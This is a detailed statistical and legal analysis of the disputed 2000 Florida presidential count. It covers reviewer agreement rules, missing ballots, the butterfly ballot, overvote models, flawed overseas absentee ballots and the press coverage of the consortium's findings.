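NORC removed only one reviewer for poor work, after 80 ballots. It saw signs of bias towards a candidate, but The Washington Post's check found errors that would have given votes to both candidates, which suggests that the reviewer was inaccurate rather than biased. The public file includes this reviewer's codes, but the published analyses leave them out.

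### How the agreement rule could change the winner

Keating preferred two-of-three agreement to unanimity, arguing that unanimity sometimes lets one reviewer overrule the other two. Under the dimple rule, with all uncounted ballots included, the choice between these two standards alone changes the winner.

The following calculation combines Keating's counts of disputed votes with his figure for overvotes and the certified result. Neither Keating nor the consortium published it.

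All three reviewers saw a vote for Bush on 8,226 ballots and a vote for Gore on 7,658, so Bush gains a net 568 votes if all three must agree. Exactly two reviewers saw a vote for Bush on another 2,126 ballots and a vote for Gore on another 2,452. Including these ballots reduces Bush's net gain to 242. Only one reviewer saw a vote for Bush on a further 1,661 ballots and a vote for Gore on a further 1,883. Including these as well reduces Bush's net gain to 20.

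Gore's net gain of 885 from overvotes stays fixed because most overvotes had only one reviewer. Bush's resulting margin is his certified lead of 537 plus his gain from undervotes, minus 885.

| Reviewers who must see a vote | Bush's net gain from undervotes | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 568 | 537 + 568 − 885 | Bush by 220 |
| At least two | 242 | 537 + 242 − 885 | Gore by 106 |
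| At least one | 20 | 537 + 20 − 885 | Gore by 328 |

Bush does better under unanimity because the disputed cards leaned towards Gore. On Votomatic equipment, Gore had 47% of the votes that all three reviewers saw and 53% of those on which they split. Geography is one likely reason. The economist Bruce Hansen's *Recounts From Undervotes* (2003) gives the Miami Herald's ballot data by county, excluding absentee ballots. In those data, dimples made up 65% of the undervotes in Palm Beach County, which Gore won by almost two to one, but only 17% in Miami-Dade. Broward, a heavily Democratic county, may also have contributed. Its canvassing board had already counted many of the clearer marks, so the cards left for NORC's reviewers were probably harder to read.

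Requiring all three reviewers to agree sometimes hurts Bush. Under the two-corner rule, his net gain on punch cards is 383 votes if all three must agree, 435 if two must and 497 if one is enough. Gore's published 105-vote lead under that rule would therefore probably hold if unanimity were required, and might grow a little.

The 106-vote result is within one vote of the consortium's published margin of 107 for Gore under the dimple rule, probably by coincidence. In Keating's breakdown of net gains by equipment, which also uses two-of-three agreement, Bush's gain from undervotes is 300 instead of 242. Nearly all of the difference comes from optical ballots, so the two tables probably cover slightly different sets of ballots. The published margin also includes the Orange County correction, which the calculation above leaves out.

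The best check on the result under unanimous agreement is Elhauge's summary in the Washington Examiner. It counts 24 combinations of the consortium's rules for a full statewide recount: two rules for optical ballots, six for punch cards and two for agreement. Gore and Bush each won 12. Elhauge says the six Gore victories reported in the press all used the weaker agreement rule and the looser optical rule, but Keating says the count behind the 115-vote victory accepted only limited marks on optical ballots. A Bush win under unanimity is consistent with Elhauge's summary, but Elhauge gives no margins, so the figure of 220 remains unconfirmed.

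All of these results also depend on Gore's 885 votes from overvotes. The error in that figure is probably smaller than for dimples, but it can be measured directly from NORC's file only in the three counties where the consortium tried out three reviewers.

### The ballots the counties could not find

The counties' election reports, after corrections, implied that there should have been 176,343 uncounted ballots to examine. NORC received 175,010, which is 1,333 fewer. (Elhauge puts the shortfall at 1,345.)

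Ballots could be missing from the review because officials failed to separate them from the counted ones, even if none had been physically lost. David Leahy, Miami-Dade's election supervisor, had come up with the idea of using card readers to pick out undervotes because the county was short of time. Keating notes that the Florida Supreme Court then adopted the idea for the whole state without establishing whether other counties could do it. Optical and Datavote counties had no software for it, and neither did Votomatic counties with different card readers. The recount that the US Supreme Court stopped would have had the same problem and much less time to fix it.

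Sorting by machine also did not always reproduce the election-day result. Officials who used optical equipment told the project that humidity or the light setting could change which ballots a scanner rejected. When Orange County re-sorted its ballots for NORC, it found that 512 ballots rejected in November were valid and looked just like those its scanners had accepted. They contained 249 votes for Gore, 184 for Bush and 79 for other candidates. The consortium added them to the starting totals, so they are not part of the shortfall of 1,333. Unlike dimpled ballots, these were properly marked, and any counting rule would accept them. They would have cut Bush's certified lead by 65 votes.

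The remaining 1,333 missing ballots probably contained between 50 and 120 votes for all candidates together. About a quarter of them were optical ballots, and most of the others were Votomatic overvotes. At the recovery rates Keating found, 1,000 Votomatic overvotes would contain about 8 votes. The other 333 ballots would contain about 41 if they were all optical overvotes and 112 if they were all optical undervotes. If the missing ballots were instead a typical mixture of everything NORC examined, they would contain about 190 votes.

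Only the difference between the candidates matters, and that would be smaller still. If there were 120 votes, Bush would have needed to win them 81 to 39 to cancel Gore's smallest published lead of 42. That is unlikely, since recoverable optical ballots tended to favour Gore.

In the worst case, though, if all 1,333 missing ballots had contained votes for the same candidate, they could have reversed any of the consortium's results, as well as the certified one. Anything close to this would have required someone to pick out ballots by how people had voted, and the recovery rates from the surviving ballots would then be no guide to the missing ones.

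Elhauge reports that the project's lead statistician considered margins of less than a few hundred votes "too close to call" because of the missing ballots. The number of missing ballots seems too small to justify that threshold on its own, but disagreement between reviewers does justify it, since changing the agreement rule moved the dimple result by 548 votes. The experts whom Tanner and Crenson consulted also thought such small margins could not be definitive.

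Elhauge also objected that the consortium had examined only the 3% of ballots that machines had rejected. Examining the other 97% might have revealed votes that a machine had given to the wrong candidate, or ballots that should not have counted. Orange County's experience gives this objection some support, because scanners that wrongly reject ballots may also wrongly accept some. But nobody knows how often that happened or which candidate it helped.

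### Did the official hand counts favour Gore?

During the dispute, Republicans argued that hand counts in Democratic counties would be biased. Elhauge claimed that the boards in Palm Beach and Broward kept changing their standard, first requiring a hole in the card, then accepting dimples when the stricter rule yielded few votes for Gore, and finally using their discretion to decide which dimples counted.

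Hansen used precinct records from Broward, Palm Beach and the 112 of Miami-Dade's 613 precincts that had been recounted before the county stopped to test for bias. Ignoring votes for minor candidates, the test compares Gore's share *p* of each precinct's machine-read votes with his share *q* of the votes that the canvassing board found among the undervotes. If machines failed at random and the board read the cards fairly, *q* should equal *p* on average, so a precinct that gave Gore 70% of its machine-read votes should also give him about 70% of the votes found among its undervotes.

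Other causes would produce different patterns. If rough handling had made the marks, they would fall on the candidates' chads regardless of how the precinct had voted, and *q* would be about the same everywhere. A board that favoured Gore would push *q* above *p*. If certain kinds of voters were more likely to punch badly, *q* would also depend on who lived in the precinct.

To separate these possibilities, Hansen estimated how *q* changed with *p*, using a model that allows precincts to vary more than chance would predict. On the model's scale, a fair count corresponds to a slope of 1, and a slope nearer 0 would suggest mishandling. The estimates were 1.22 in Palm Beach, 0.87 in Miami-Dade and 0.81 in Broward, with standard errors of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.11. None is significantly different from 1. Hansen also found no significant shift towards either candidate in any of the counties, and the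 demographic variables had no significant effect. A separate analysis of absentee ballots gave a similar result. There was weak evidence that voters who left faint marks leaned slightly towards Bush.

This is good evidence against large-scale favouritism, but the test could have missed a bias of a few dozen votes. The three boards had found 2,537 votes for Bush or Gore in the regular precincts. Even with no bias and no extra variation between precincts, chance could easily move the difference between the candidates by 90 votes in either direction.

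The test also takes as given which counties had a recount and how loose their standards were. According to official figures Hansen cites, Broward's hand count added 1,142 votes for Gore and 579 for Bush. The net gain of 563 is larger than Bush's certified statewide lead, although the recovered votes split much as the machine-read votes had. A loose standard in a heavily Democratic county helps Gore even if the board applies it fairly. Hansen's result therefore counters the charge that boards favoured Gore when they read individual cards, but not Elhauge's complaint that they could choose a looser rule after seeing how the count was going.

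### Random error and one-sided error

Random errors partly cancel out, unlike one-sided errors, which add up. Based on the figures in the agreement example, Gore would win by 71 votes on average if a recount used the dimple rule and let one randomly chosen NORC reviewer decide each undervote. If the choices were independent, the result would typically vary by about 42 votes, and Bush would win roughly one such recount in 20. Gore would therefore usually win even if reviewers split on more than 8,000 ballots.

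Suppose instead that reviewers consistently missed 2% of the potential votes for Bush and none of those for Gore. At least one reviewer saw a Bush vote on 12,013 ballots, so Bush would lose about 240 votes, nearly six times the typical random variation. With 100 times as many similar ballots, this loss would be 100 times as large, while the random variation would grow only tenfold.

Adding reviewers reduces random error, because they are unlikely to all make the same slip, but it doesn't correct a tendency they all share, such as missing faint dents under poor light. Balancing the teams by party would help with the partisan gap that NORC found, but only if the two sides' tendencies were about equally strong. In NORC's data, the gap was much larger for Bush's chad than for Gore's.

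Agreement rates also can't reveal an error that all the reviewers share. If all three miss the same dimple, they agree, and the card goes into the data as blank. Agreement rates can't reveal missing ballots either, because reviewers can't disagree about ballots they never see. To find out whether a loss is one-sided, investigators need to compare the number of ballots in each precinct with an independent record, as NORC did with the election-day reports, and then look at which precincts have too few.

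## What voters marked and what they meant

Both reviews recorded marks on ballots, and the news organisations then used counting rules to turn some of those marks into votes. Neither step establishes what a voter wanted. A legally valid vote is a mark that officials must count by law, and an intention is the choice the voter was trying to make. In Florida, the two often differed. A voter who dimpled Gore's chad may have intended a vote that would not count under most rules. A voter who punched a clean hole for the wrong candidate by mistake still cast a valid vote. A voter who punched two holes may have wanted only one of the candidates, but officials had no lawful way to choose between them.

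### Instructions or intent

According to Keating, some people judge a failed vote by how closely the voter followed the instructions, and others by whether an official can tell what the voter meant. Both parties have argued for each standard in other recounts.

In a concurring opinion in *Bush v. Gore*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist favoured judging ballots by the voting instructions. According to a commentary on FindLaw, he noted that a notice in punch-card booths told voters to check that their holes were clean and that no chips still hung from the card. If a voter ignored the notice, the machine arguably made no error when it passed over the card. Barry Richard, one of Bush's lawyers, argued similarly in Florida that Gore had to show that voters had lost their votes through something other than their own fault, according to the Hoover Institution's account of the litigation. Consistency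 is a practical reason to prefer this view. Pam Iorio, Tampa's election supervisor, feared a statewide hand recount because people would have to make millions of subjective judgements, whereas machines apply one consistent standard, even if an imperfect one.

Florida's legislature had chosen intent, and Stevens's dissent in *Bush v. Gore* lists similar statutes from many other states, including one in Montana under which officials discard a vote only if they cannot determine the voter's choice. The main argument for this view is that elections exist to find out what voters want, and instructions are only a means to that end. Voters also can't control whether the machine is clogged with old chads, although they would have found the resulting dimple by checking the card, as the notice advised. Sometimes the instructions themselves cause the error. Duval County spread the presidential candidates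 over two pages and told people to vote on every page, so voters who followed the instructions spoiled their ballots.

The intent view can lead to miscounted votes as well as inconsistent judgements, because an official who looks too hard for intent may find a vote where the voter meant to cast none. In *Bush v. Gore, 531 U.S. 98 (2000)*, reproduced by Justia, the US Supreme Court noted that about 2% of ballots nationwide register no vote for president, some because the voter deliberately chose nobody.

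### Did a dimple mean a vote?

Keating tested whether incomplete marks were accidental by comparing them with the rest of the ballot. Florida also elected a US senator that day, and most people voted for the same party in both races. Some Votomatic counties had saved computer files of every hole the card reader detected, and Keating used about 3 million valid votes from these files to measure how often people did this. He then took undervotes with a single mark in the presidential section and checked whether the mark and the Senate vote were for the same party.

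| Mark for president | Same party for Senate, Democrats | Same party for Senate, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid punch-card vote | 86% | 83% |
| Dimple or one detached corner | 82% | 79% |
| Two or three detached corners | 71% | 75% |
| Fully punched, but an undervote | 77% | 74% |
| Optical, wrong ink colour | 82% | 77% |
| Optical, oval only partly filled | 75% | 68% |
| Optical, mark away from the oval | 77% | 72% |

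If rough handling had caused the dimples, a dimple at Gore's chad would be unrelated to the voter's choice for the Senate. The Senate votes on the cards with a dimple or one loose corner split almost evenly between the parties, so random marks would have matched the party of the Senate vote only about half the time. The actual rates are close to those for valid votes, which is strong evidence that most dimples were connected with what the voter wanted.

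This allows a rough estimate, which Keating did not publish. The estimate assumes that every faint mark was either a real vote, which matched the voter's Senate vote as often as valid votes did, or an accident, which matched half the time. On that assumption, nearly nine in ten faint marks were real votes. The true share could be higher or lower, because people who punch weakly may split their vote between parties more or less often than other voters.

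Dimples matched the Senate vote better than chads with two or three loose corners did, although most counting rules treat loose corners as better evidence. The loose-corner group had only 951 cards, compared with 15,151 in the dimple group, and the two groups may have come from different counties. Still, the test does not support the idea that a dimple is a less meaningful mark.

It also can't distinguish a failed vote from an abandoned one. Someone who started to press Gore's chad, then changed their mind and left the race blank, would probably still be a Democrat and vote for the Democratic Senate candidate. Some of the dimples may come from such voters, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the accountants found a link between undervotes and poor machine maintenance, which wouldn't lead voters to change their minds.

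The test is of little use for a single card. About 18% of the faint marks for Gore were on cards with a Senate vote outside his party, but so were 14% of valid Gore votes, so a mismatch is poor evidence that a faint mark was an accident. A match is also weak evidence that it was deliberate, because half of all accidental marks would match. A canvassing board that accepted only matching cards would mostly be rejecting votes from people who had split their ticket on purpose.

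### Overvotes that no recount could credit

Voters marked Gore's name on 80,772 overvotes and Bush's on 40,073. Both totals include the 11,409 ballots marked for both men. Gore appeared on about 40,700 more overvotes than Bush, roughly 75 times the certified margin. No recount could have given these ballots to any candidate, except for the small share that were legally valid, such as those on which a voter marked a candidate and also wrote in the same name.

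A name marked on an overvoted ballot may not be the voter's real choice. In *Overvoting and Representation* (2001), Herron and Sekhon suggest several reasons for overvoting. Some people may spoil a ballot on purpose because they dislike all the candidates. Others may think they have to vote separately for president and vice president, or confuse Gore's running mate, Lieberman, with the word "Libertarian" beside another candidate. Voters overvoted on 1.8% of ballots in Florida but only about 0.4% in Texas, even after Herron and Sekhon excluded Texas voting systems that make overvoting impossible. It is hard to see why deliberate spoiling would be more than four times as common in Florida, so confusion probably caused most of the difference.

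In Palm Beach County much of the confusion came from the "butterfly" ballot. The election supervisor, Theresa LePore, had split the candidates over two facing pages so that the type could be larger, with one column of punch holes between them. The holes alternated between the left and right pages. Bush, listed first on the left, had the first hole, and Pat Buchanan, the Reform Party's conservative candidate, listed first on the right, had the second. Gore was listed second on the left but had the third hole. A voter who read only the left page would see Gore listed second and might punch the second hole for him.

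Some voters punched more than one hole. Keating found 8,170 ballots punched for both Gore and a candidate whose hole was next to his, either Buchanan or the Socialist David McReynolds. Another 1,668 were punched for both Bush and Buchanan, the only candidate next to Bush. If all these voters wanted the major-party candidate, Gore lost a net 6,502 votes because of the design.

Duval's ballot listed five candidates on the first page and five more on the second. Keating counted voters who chose only Bush or only Gore on the first page and then one candidate on the second. Gore lost 7,050 votes this way and Bush lost 4,465, a net loss for Gore of 2,585 in a heavily Republican county.

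Both calculations assume that the mark for the minor candidate was always the mistake. Mebane used a method described below to estimate what share of two-mark overvotes represented a real choice of Bush or Gore. The estimates for Palm Beach were 89% of Gore's overvotes and 63% of Bush's, and for Duval 85% and 74%. Applying these rates to Keating's counts gives Gore a net loss of about 6,200 votes in Palm Beach and 2,700 in Duval, so the assumption makes little difference.

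The pattern across thousands of cards makes it very likely that most Palm Beach voters who marked both Gore and Buchanan wanted Gore. But officials count ballots one at a time and cannot tell from a single card which candidate the voter wanted. Because the ballot is secret, they also cannot ask the voter.

### Valid votes for the wrong candidate

Other Palm Beach voters mistakenly punched only Buchanan's hole. The machines correctly counted these ballots for Buchanan, and a perfect hand recount would have done the same. Neither newspaper review could have found these errors, because the reviewers looked only at overvotes and undervotes, which the machines had not counted.

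Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, estimated the number of such votes in several ways. They first used the 1996 election results and each county's population to predict Buchanan's vote in 3,053 counties across the country. Their method gave little or no weight to counties with extreme results, so that a few odd counties could not distort the predictions. They predicted 438 votes for him in Palm Beach, but he received 3,411, or 2,973 more. This was the largest anomaly in the country in their main model and the second largest in some variants.

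Palm Beach used the butterfly layout at polling places but not on absentee ballots, so Wand and colleagues could compare the two to test whether the layout caused Buchanan's unusual result. Buchanan won 0.85% of the election-day vote and 0.22% of the absentee vote, and no other Florida county had a statistically significant gap. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes, 2,456 fewer than the 3,310 he received.

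They also found that Buchanan's support was higher in precincts that favoured Bill Nelson, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, whereas other Reform candidates did worse there. Stored images of individual ballots showed the same pattern. Among people who voted for Nelson, 10.2 in every 1,000 chose Buchanan on election day, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 on absentee ballots. Multiplying the difference of 8.5 per 1,000 by Nelson's 269,835 election-day votes gives about 2,300 mistaken votes. Since 89.6% of absentee Nelson voters chose Gore, Wand and colleagues concluded that Gore had lost at least 2,000 votes, nearly four times Bush's certified lead.

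The weakest assumption is that absentee voters resemble people who vote at polling places. Wand and colleagues acknowledge that voters choose whether to vote absentee. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. For Gore to have lost fewer than 537 votes this way, about 8 in every 1,000 election-day Nelson voters would have to have intended to vote for Buchanan, almost five times the absentee rate. Something would also have to explain why this gap existed in Palm Beach and nowhere else in Florida.

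Bush's strategist Karl Rove said that Buchanan had strong support in Palm Beach County. Buchanan's sister, who managed his campaign, was startled, because the campaign had never bought an advertisement there. Like Rove, the economist Alexander Tabarrok doubted that anything unusual had happened. In the Independent Institute's *Are There 3,000 Nazis in Palm Beach County?*, he pointed out that Buchanan had received 0.78% in Palm Beach and an average of 0.46% in Florida's other counties, and had done even better in places like Calhoun. But Calhoun cast only about 5,000 ballots, so a few dozen votes change its percentage a lot, and Palm Beach is much more Democratic than most of the counties in that average. Tabarrok conceded that a fuller analysis might find the result unusual.

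In *A Statistical Assessment of Buchanan's Vote in Palm Beach County*, Smith (2002) criticised Wand and colleagues for not checking their model's assumptions against the data in detail. His model, based on Florida's other 66 counties, predicted 371 votes for Buchanan in Palm Beach County, with a 95% range of 219 to 534. He put the excess at 2,500 or more. His county totals could not show which candidate these voters had meant to choose, but he found other evidence persuasive that most had meant to choose Gore. In UW News' *Computer model adds to doubts about Palm Beach County election tally* (2000), the engineer Michael Brett gave a lower estimate of 1,499 or more, which is still nearly three times Bush's winning margin in Florida.

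Wand and colleagues had served as unpaid expert witnesses in one of the voters' lawsuits over the ballot, so they had an interest in the dispute. The courts never tested their evidence, because the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the ballot was lawful even if everything the voters alleged was true. Smith adds that there appears to be no legal basis for overturning an election because its result is inconsistent with a statistical prediction.

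### What better voting equipment might have changed

Mebane, who also worked on the butterfly study, tried to estimate how many overvotes statewide contained a real choice. The data covered about 94,300 election-day overvotes with a mark for Bush or Gore but not both: 70,020 for Gore and 24,288 for Bush.

The model divides overvoters into "true" voters, who wanted one of the two men and made a mistake, and "random" voters, whose marks mean nothing. True voters should behave in the Senate race like people who marked one presidential candidate, and random voters should choose between the two main Senate candidates as if by tossing a coin. The share of true voters, β, is then

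β = P₂(S₂ − ½) / P₁(S₁ − ½)

P is the share of ballots with a valid vote for one of the main Senate candidates, and S is the share of those votes that went to the presidential candidate's own party. The subscript 1 means ballots with one presidential mark, and 2 means overvotes. As an invented example, suppose 94% of one-mark Gore voters cast a valid Senate vote and 90% of those chose Nelson, while the figures for Gore overvotes are 85% and 80%. Then β is (0.85 × 0.30) / (0.94 × 0.40), or about 68%.

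That is Mebane's actual statewide estimate for Gore's overvotes, and the estimate for Bush's was 45%. These rates give 46,465 intended votes for Gore and 10,939 for Bush, a net gain of 35,526 for Gore.

The assumption that random voters choose Nelson half the time may be wrong. Herron and Sekhon found that overvoting in Broward and Miami-Dade was more common in precincts with many registered Democrats. If careless voters there lean Democratic, more than half of the "random" Gore voters would pick Nelson, and the model would wrongly count some of them as true voters. In the invented example, raising their rate from 50% to 70% lowers β from 68% to 45%. Mebane reports a related problem in Broward, where people who marked Gore and one other candidate were slightly more likely to choose Nelson than ordinary Gore voters were. The model can fit this only if at least 95% of random voters also chose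 Nelson. Mebane capped the ratio in such cases instead of changing the model.

But Gore's lead doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if every one of Bush's overvotes was meant for him, Gore would overtake him if only about 36% of Gore's own overvotes were meant for Gore. Without this imbalance, even a large number of lost votes would not be enough to change the winner. Morse, Herron and colleagues (2024), in *Election Administration Harms and Ballot Design*, estimate that Broward's ballot design led about 25,000 people to skip the 2018 Senate race, which was decided by about 10,000 votes, but conclude that it did not change the winner.

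Mebane also considers a sceptic who accepts that many overvoters resembled Gore voters but denies that they meant to vote for him, since a Democrat can spoil a ballot deliberately. (Inferring an AI model's motives from its behaviour raises a similar difficulty.) Mebane replies that overvotes were about five times as frequent in Palm Beach as in Pinellas County, although the estimated share of true voters was similar. A confusing ballot can explain that difference if the overvotes were mistakes, but it is hard to believe that it made people five times as likely to spoil their votes on purpose.

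Finally, Mebane estimates what would have happened if every county had used polling-place optical scanners that returned ballots with mistakes. Overvotes were so rare in the counties that did this that Mebane expects at least 90% of the lost true votes would have counted, and Gore would have won by "something like 30,000 votes". This estimate, which Mebane calls a ballpark answer, assumes that voters elsewhere would have responded to the warnings in the same way and that Palm Beach and Duval would also have had better ballots. Keating found that none of the counties with these scanners had a defective ballot design, so their low error rates reflect clear layouts as well as the scanners.

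Escambia County helps separate the two because it had precinct scanners, but officials had switched off the warning. In Columbia County, the warning seems not to have worked in many precincts. Together, these counties had about 23 two-mark Gore overvotes for every 1,000 certified Gore votes, compared with about one in the other precinct-scanner counties.

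## What "the true outcome" can mean

Bush won Florida by 537 certified votes. Gore led by 42 to 171 votes when the consortium included every uncounted ballot, and Mebane estimated that better voting equipment would have given him a lead of around 30,000. All of these could be correct, because "Who really won?" can mean at least five things.

| Question | Best-supported answer | Main uncertainty |
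|---|---|---|
| Who won in law? | Bush | None that matters in practice |
| Who would have won the recount that the US Supreme Court stopped? | Probably Bush, by a few hundred votes | Whether the judge in charge would have added overvotes |
| Who had more valid votes under a stated counting rule? | Gore, by 42 to 171, under the six rules the Associated Press reported | How many reviewers must agree on a mark |
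| Who had more votes once unlawful ones are removed? | Bush by about 250 if nothing else changes, but Gore if the uncounted ballots are also added | Who received the unlawful votes, and how many were really unlawful |
| Whom did more voters mean to choose? | Gore, by thousands | The size of his lead |

The legal answer is the easiest. The Electoral College elected Bush, and a newspaper review has no legal force, so it cannot strengthen or weaken a legal claim. The New Republic's November 2001 editorial *Count Down* made this point against The New York Times, which had written that the consortium's review strengthened Bush's "legal claim" to the White House.

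The evidence about voters' intentions is nearly as one-sided, but it favours Gore. Wand and colleagues attributed more than 2,000 lost Gore votes to the butterfly ballot alone, and Mebane's figure for overvotes is more than ten times as large. Neither estimate covers people who never received a ballot, such as eligible voters whom officials had wrongly listed as felons. The New Republic had no doubt that more Florida voters preferred Gore, but it accepted that votes rather than preferences decide elections.

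The question about valid votes has no answer until someone states a counting rule, a set of ballots and an agreement rule. It is then a factual question, although reviewers can still misread a card. Gore has the better claim on this question, mainly because of the write-in overvotes, but a stricter agreement rule can erase his lead.

### The recount that the US Supreme Court stopped

The consortium estimated that Bush would have won this recount by 430 votes if it had covered only undervotes, and by 493 if each county had done what its canvassing board described. Both estimates are based on the instructions staying the same throughout the count, but Terry Lewis, the trial judge overseeing it, may have been about to change them.

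On 9 December 2000, the day the count stopped, Lewis sent a note to the chairman of the Charlotte County canvassing board. He asked the chairman to set overvotes aside and report how many showed the voter's clear intent, and added, "I will rule on the issue for all counties." Newsweek published the note in November 2001, and *So Bush Did Steal the White House* (Parry, 2001) quotes the main passage.

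Lewis would probably have included the overvotes. If he had considered them outside his authority, he could have told the board to ignore them. Instead, he scheduled a hearing on the question for 13 December, and he later told the Orlando Sentinel that he might well have ordered every board to examine them. Write-in overvotes also met the legal standard, the voter's clear intent, better than dimples did. Nine counties told the consortium's Florida newspapers that they had intended to count recoverable overvotes anyway, and another nine said they might have counted them.

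Bush's lawyers would also have struggled to object to counting overvotes. Keating points out that they had told the US Supreme Court that leaving out overvotes denied equal protection, because it gave a second chance only to people who had undervoted. They did not know that most of the recoverable overvotes were for Gore.

However, Lewis only asks for numbers in the note and puts off the decision, and he gave the interviews about a year later. The Florida Supreme Court had already considered a recount of all ballots and ordered one of undervotes, so Lewis would have been expanding a higher court's order. Keating doubts that the change would have escaped scrutiny in a dispute that had already reached the US Supreme Court twice.

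There was also very little time. Lewis's hearing was set for the day after the 12 December deadline Florida was trying to meet. The US Supreme Court noted in its opinion, quoted by FindLaw, that adding overvotes might require the counties to screen their ballots a second time. Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, who had co-chaired Bush's Florida campaign, would have had to check the accuracy of any new software for this.

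Parry concludes that the recount would probably have elected Gore. For that to happen through the overvotes, Lewis had to include them, the higher courts had to let him, the counties had to finish in time, and Gore had to come out ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened. Gore's chance of winning this way would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Someone who assumes that the courts would have stayed out and the deadline would have slipped has only two uncertain steps left, which gives Gore a 49% chance.

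So part of the disagreement is about how much of history to change. The question "What if the US Supreme Court had not stopped the count?" leaves open whether Bush could have appealed again, or whether Florida would have accepted a late result. If the deadline and the appeals stay in place, Bush is the more likely winner, but Lewis's note makes this less certain than it would seem from the consortium's margins.

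### Unlawful votes from overseas

Florida accepted absentee ballots from overseas until 17 November if voters had cast them by election day. Imai and King (2004), in *Did Illegal Overseas Absentee Ballots Decide the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?*, show that these late arrivals gave Bush 1,575 votes and Gore 836. Without them, Gore would have won the official count by 202. (That is not a lead he held on election night, because the official count includes Broward's later hand count.)

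Two New York Times reporters spent six months investigating these ballots and discussed their work in Fresh Air's interview *New York Times reporters David Barstow and Don Van Natta, Jr* (2001). They concluded that 680 of the 2,490 that counties had counted broke Florida election law. Postmarks were late, illegible or missing on 344 of them, and another 183 had been mailed within the United States. In 169 cases the voter had not registered, had not signed the envelope or had not asked for a ballot. A further 96 lacked a witness's signature or address, 19 voters had voted twice, and five ballots had arrived after the deadline. Some ballots had more than one flaw. According to CBS News, the Times found no evidence of fraud by either party.

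The flaws were on the envelopes, which officials had separated from the ballots to keep the vote secret. Both survived, but nobody could match a ballot to its envelope.

Imai and King first worked out what they could prove from the county totals without any statistical assumptions. In Escambia County, Bush had 154 overseas votes, and Gore and the minor candidates had 54 combined. Of these 208 ballots, 102 were flawed. Even if all 54 votes for the other candidates were on flawed ballots, the remaining 48 flawed ballots must have been for Bush, and all 102 could have been. Baker County counted only one overseas ballot, which was flawed and for Bush, so that vote was not secret.

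Adding up these limits for every county, they found that removing the 680 ballots could produce anything from a Gore win by 126 votes to a Bush win by 936. Treating votes for minor candidates as Bush votes, the margin depends only on β, Gore's share of the flawed ballots:

Bush's margin = 537 − 680(1 − β) + 680β = 1,360β − 143

Gore therefore wins only if he received less than about 10.5% of them.

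To estimate the actual share, Imai and King used ecological inference, a method for estimating how a group voted from totals for whole areas. They built 31 models, each using different facts about the counties, such as the race or party registration of absentee voters, and gave more weight to those the data supported better. On average, Bush still won by 251 votes, and Gore's chance of winning was 0.2%. By a simpler calculation, Bush would also have won, by about 335 votes, if the flawed ballots had split like all the late overseas ballots.

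The 0.2% figure is less precise than it looks. One model, based on the number of white absentee voters, could not rule out a Gore win when used alone, and Imai and King accept that a better model might overturn their result.

They also take the Times' legal judgements as given, noting that almost nobody had publicly disagreed with them. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Stealing the election* (2004) did disagree, citing a federal ruling of 8 December 2000 that officials could not reject an overseas ballot solely because it had no postmark. This could make some of the 344 ballots with postmark problems lawful, although the published categories don't separate missing postmarks from late ones. If at least 143 of the 680 ballots were lawful, removing the rest from the certified count could not have put Gore ahead, no matter who had cast them.

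Officials could also have treated voters equally by accepting all flawed ballots instead of rejecting them. They accepted 61.5% of flawed ballots in the six counties where the Times reported Republican pressure to accept them, 17.2% in the four counties where Republicans had pressed for rejection, and 30.0% elsewhere. Imai and King estimate that even in those four counties, 55% of the flawed ballots that officials accepted were for Bush. If the rejected ballots were similar, accepting all of them statewide would have increased his lead.

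The overseas ballots matter more when combined with a recount. The average estimate reduces Bush's lead by 286 votes, and the table applies the same reduction to several other results.

| Count | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Certified result | Bush by 537 | Bush by 251 |
| Certified result plus the Palm Beach and partial Miami-Dade hand counts | Bush by 188 | Gore by 98 |
| Stopped recount, as the counties described it | Bush by 493 | Bush by 207 |
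| All uncounted ballots in Gore's four counties | Bush by 225 | Gore by 61 |
| All uncounted ballots, any dimple | Gore by 107 | Gore by 393 |
| All uncounted ballots, each county's own rule | Gore by 171 | Gore by 457 |

The last four margins differ by 35 votes from those Imai and King published. Imai and King appear to have subtracted the 251-vote lead that Bush keeps instead of the 286-vote lead that he loses. The correction helps Gore slightly but does not change any of the winners.

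Counting all the uncounted ballots and removing the flawed overseas ones gives Gore a firmer lead than the consortium found. Under the dimple rule with unanimous reviewers, Gore would lead by about 66 votes instead of losing by 220, as he did in the earlier calculation. But if half of the 680 ballots were lawful and split like the rest, Bush would still win by about 77. The Times investigation covered only overseas ballots, so a full answer would need a similar check for ineligible people who voted at polling places.

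### How the newspapers reported the results

Most of the consortium's headlines in November 2001 were about the stopped recount, and they favoured Bush. The novelist Larry Beinhart collected six of them for an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2008). CNN ran "Florida Recount Study: Bush Still Wins", the St. Petersburg Times ran "Recount: Bush", and the New York Times ran "Study of Disputed Florida Ballots Finds Justices Did Not Cast the Deciding Vote".

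Some of the coverage was more balanced. The Associated Press opened its report with both Bush's lead in the partial recounts and Gore's lead in a full one. *Florida Recounts Would Have Favored Bush* (2001), the Washington Post's story, cautioned that the margin was below 500 votes in every scenario. The Wall Street Journal's front page announced that Bush had won "Without Supreme Court Help", but according to The Nation's *Bush and the Butterflies*, another headline in the Journal's coverage reported "Mixed Results".

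Parry objected that The New York Times wrote that Bush "would" have won a partial recount but that Gore only "might" have won a full one. But the Times was inconsistent, since another passage, quoted by Common Dreams, states that Gore "would have won" under any of seven standards. Beinhart complained that this sentence came in the fourth paragraph, and that the Times then dismissed the finding as not representing "a real-world situation", because nothing in the weeks after the election would have led to a hand recount of all 175,000 ballots.

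That is a reasonable defence of the answer about the stopped recount. No court had ordered a full recount, and Gore had not asked a court for one, though The New Republic notes that he did ask Bush to agree to a statewide count and Bush refused. But many readers also wanted to know which candidate had more valid votes, and that does not depend on whether a full count was likely.

Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR), a group that monitors the press, made much the same criticism, arguing that the newspapers had focused on how events might have played out instead of on the statewide vote. The headlines seem to have misled people. Common Dreams reports that in May 2008 a New York Times television critic wrote that the consortium had found Bush slightly ahead even in a full statewide count, although it had found Gore ahead.

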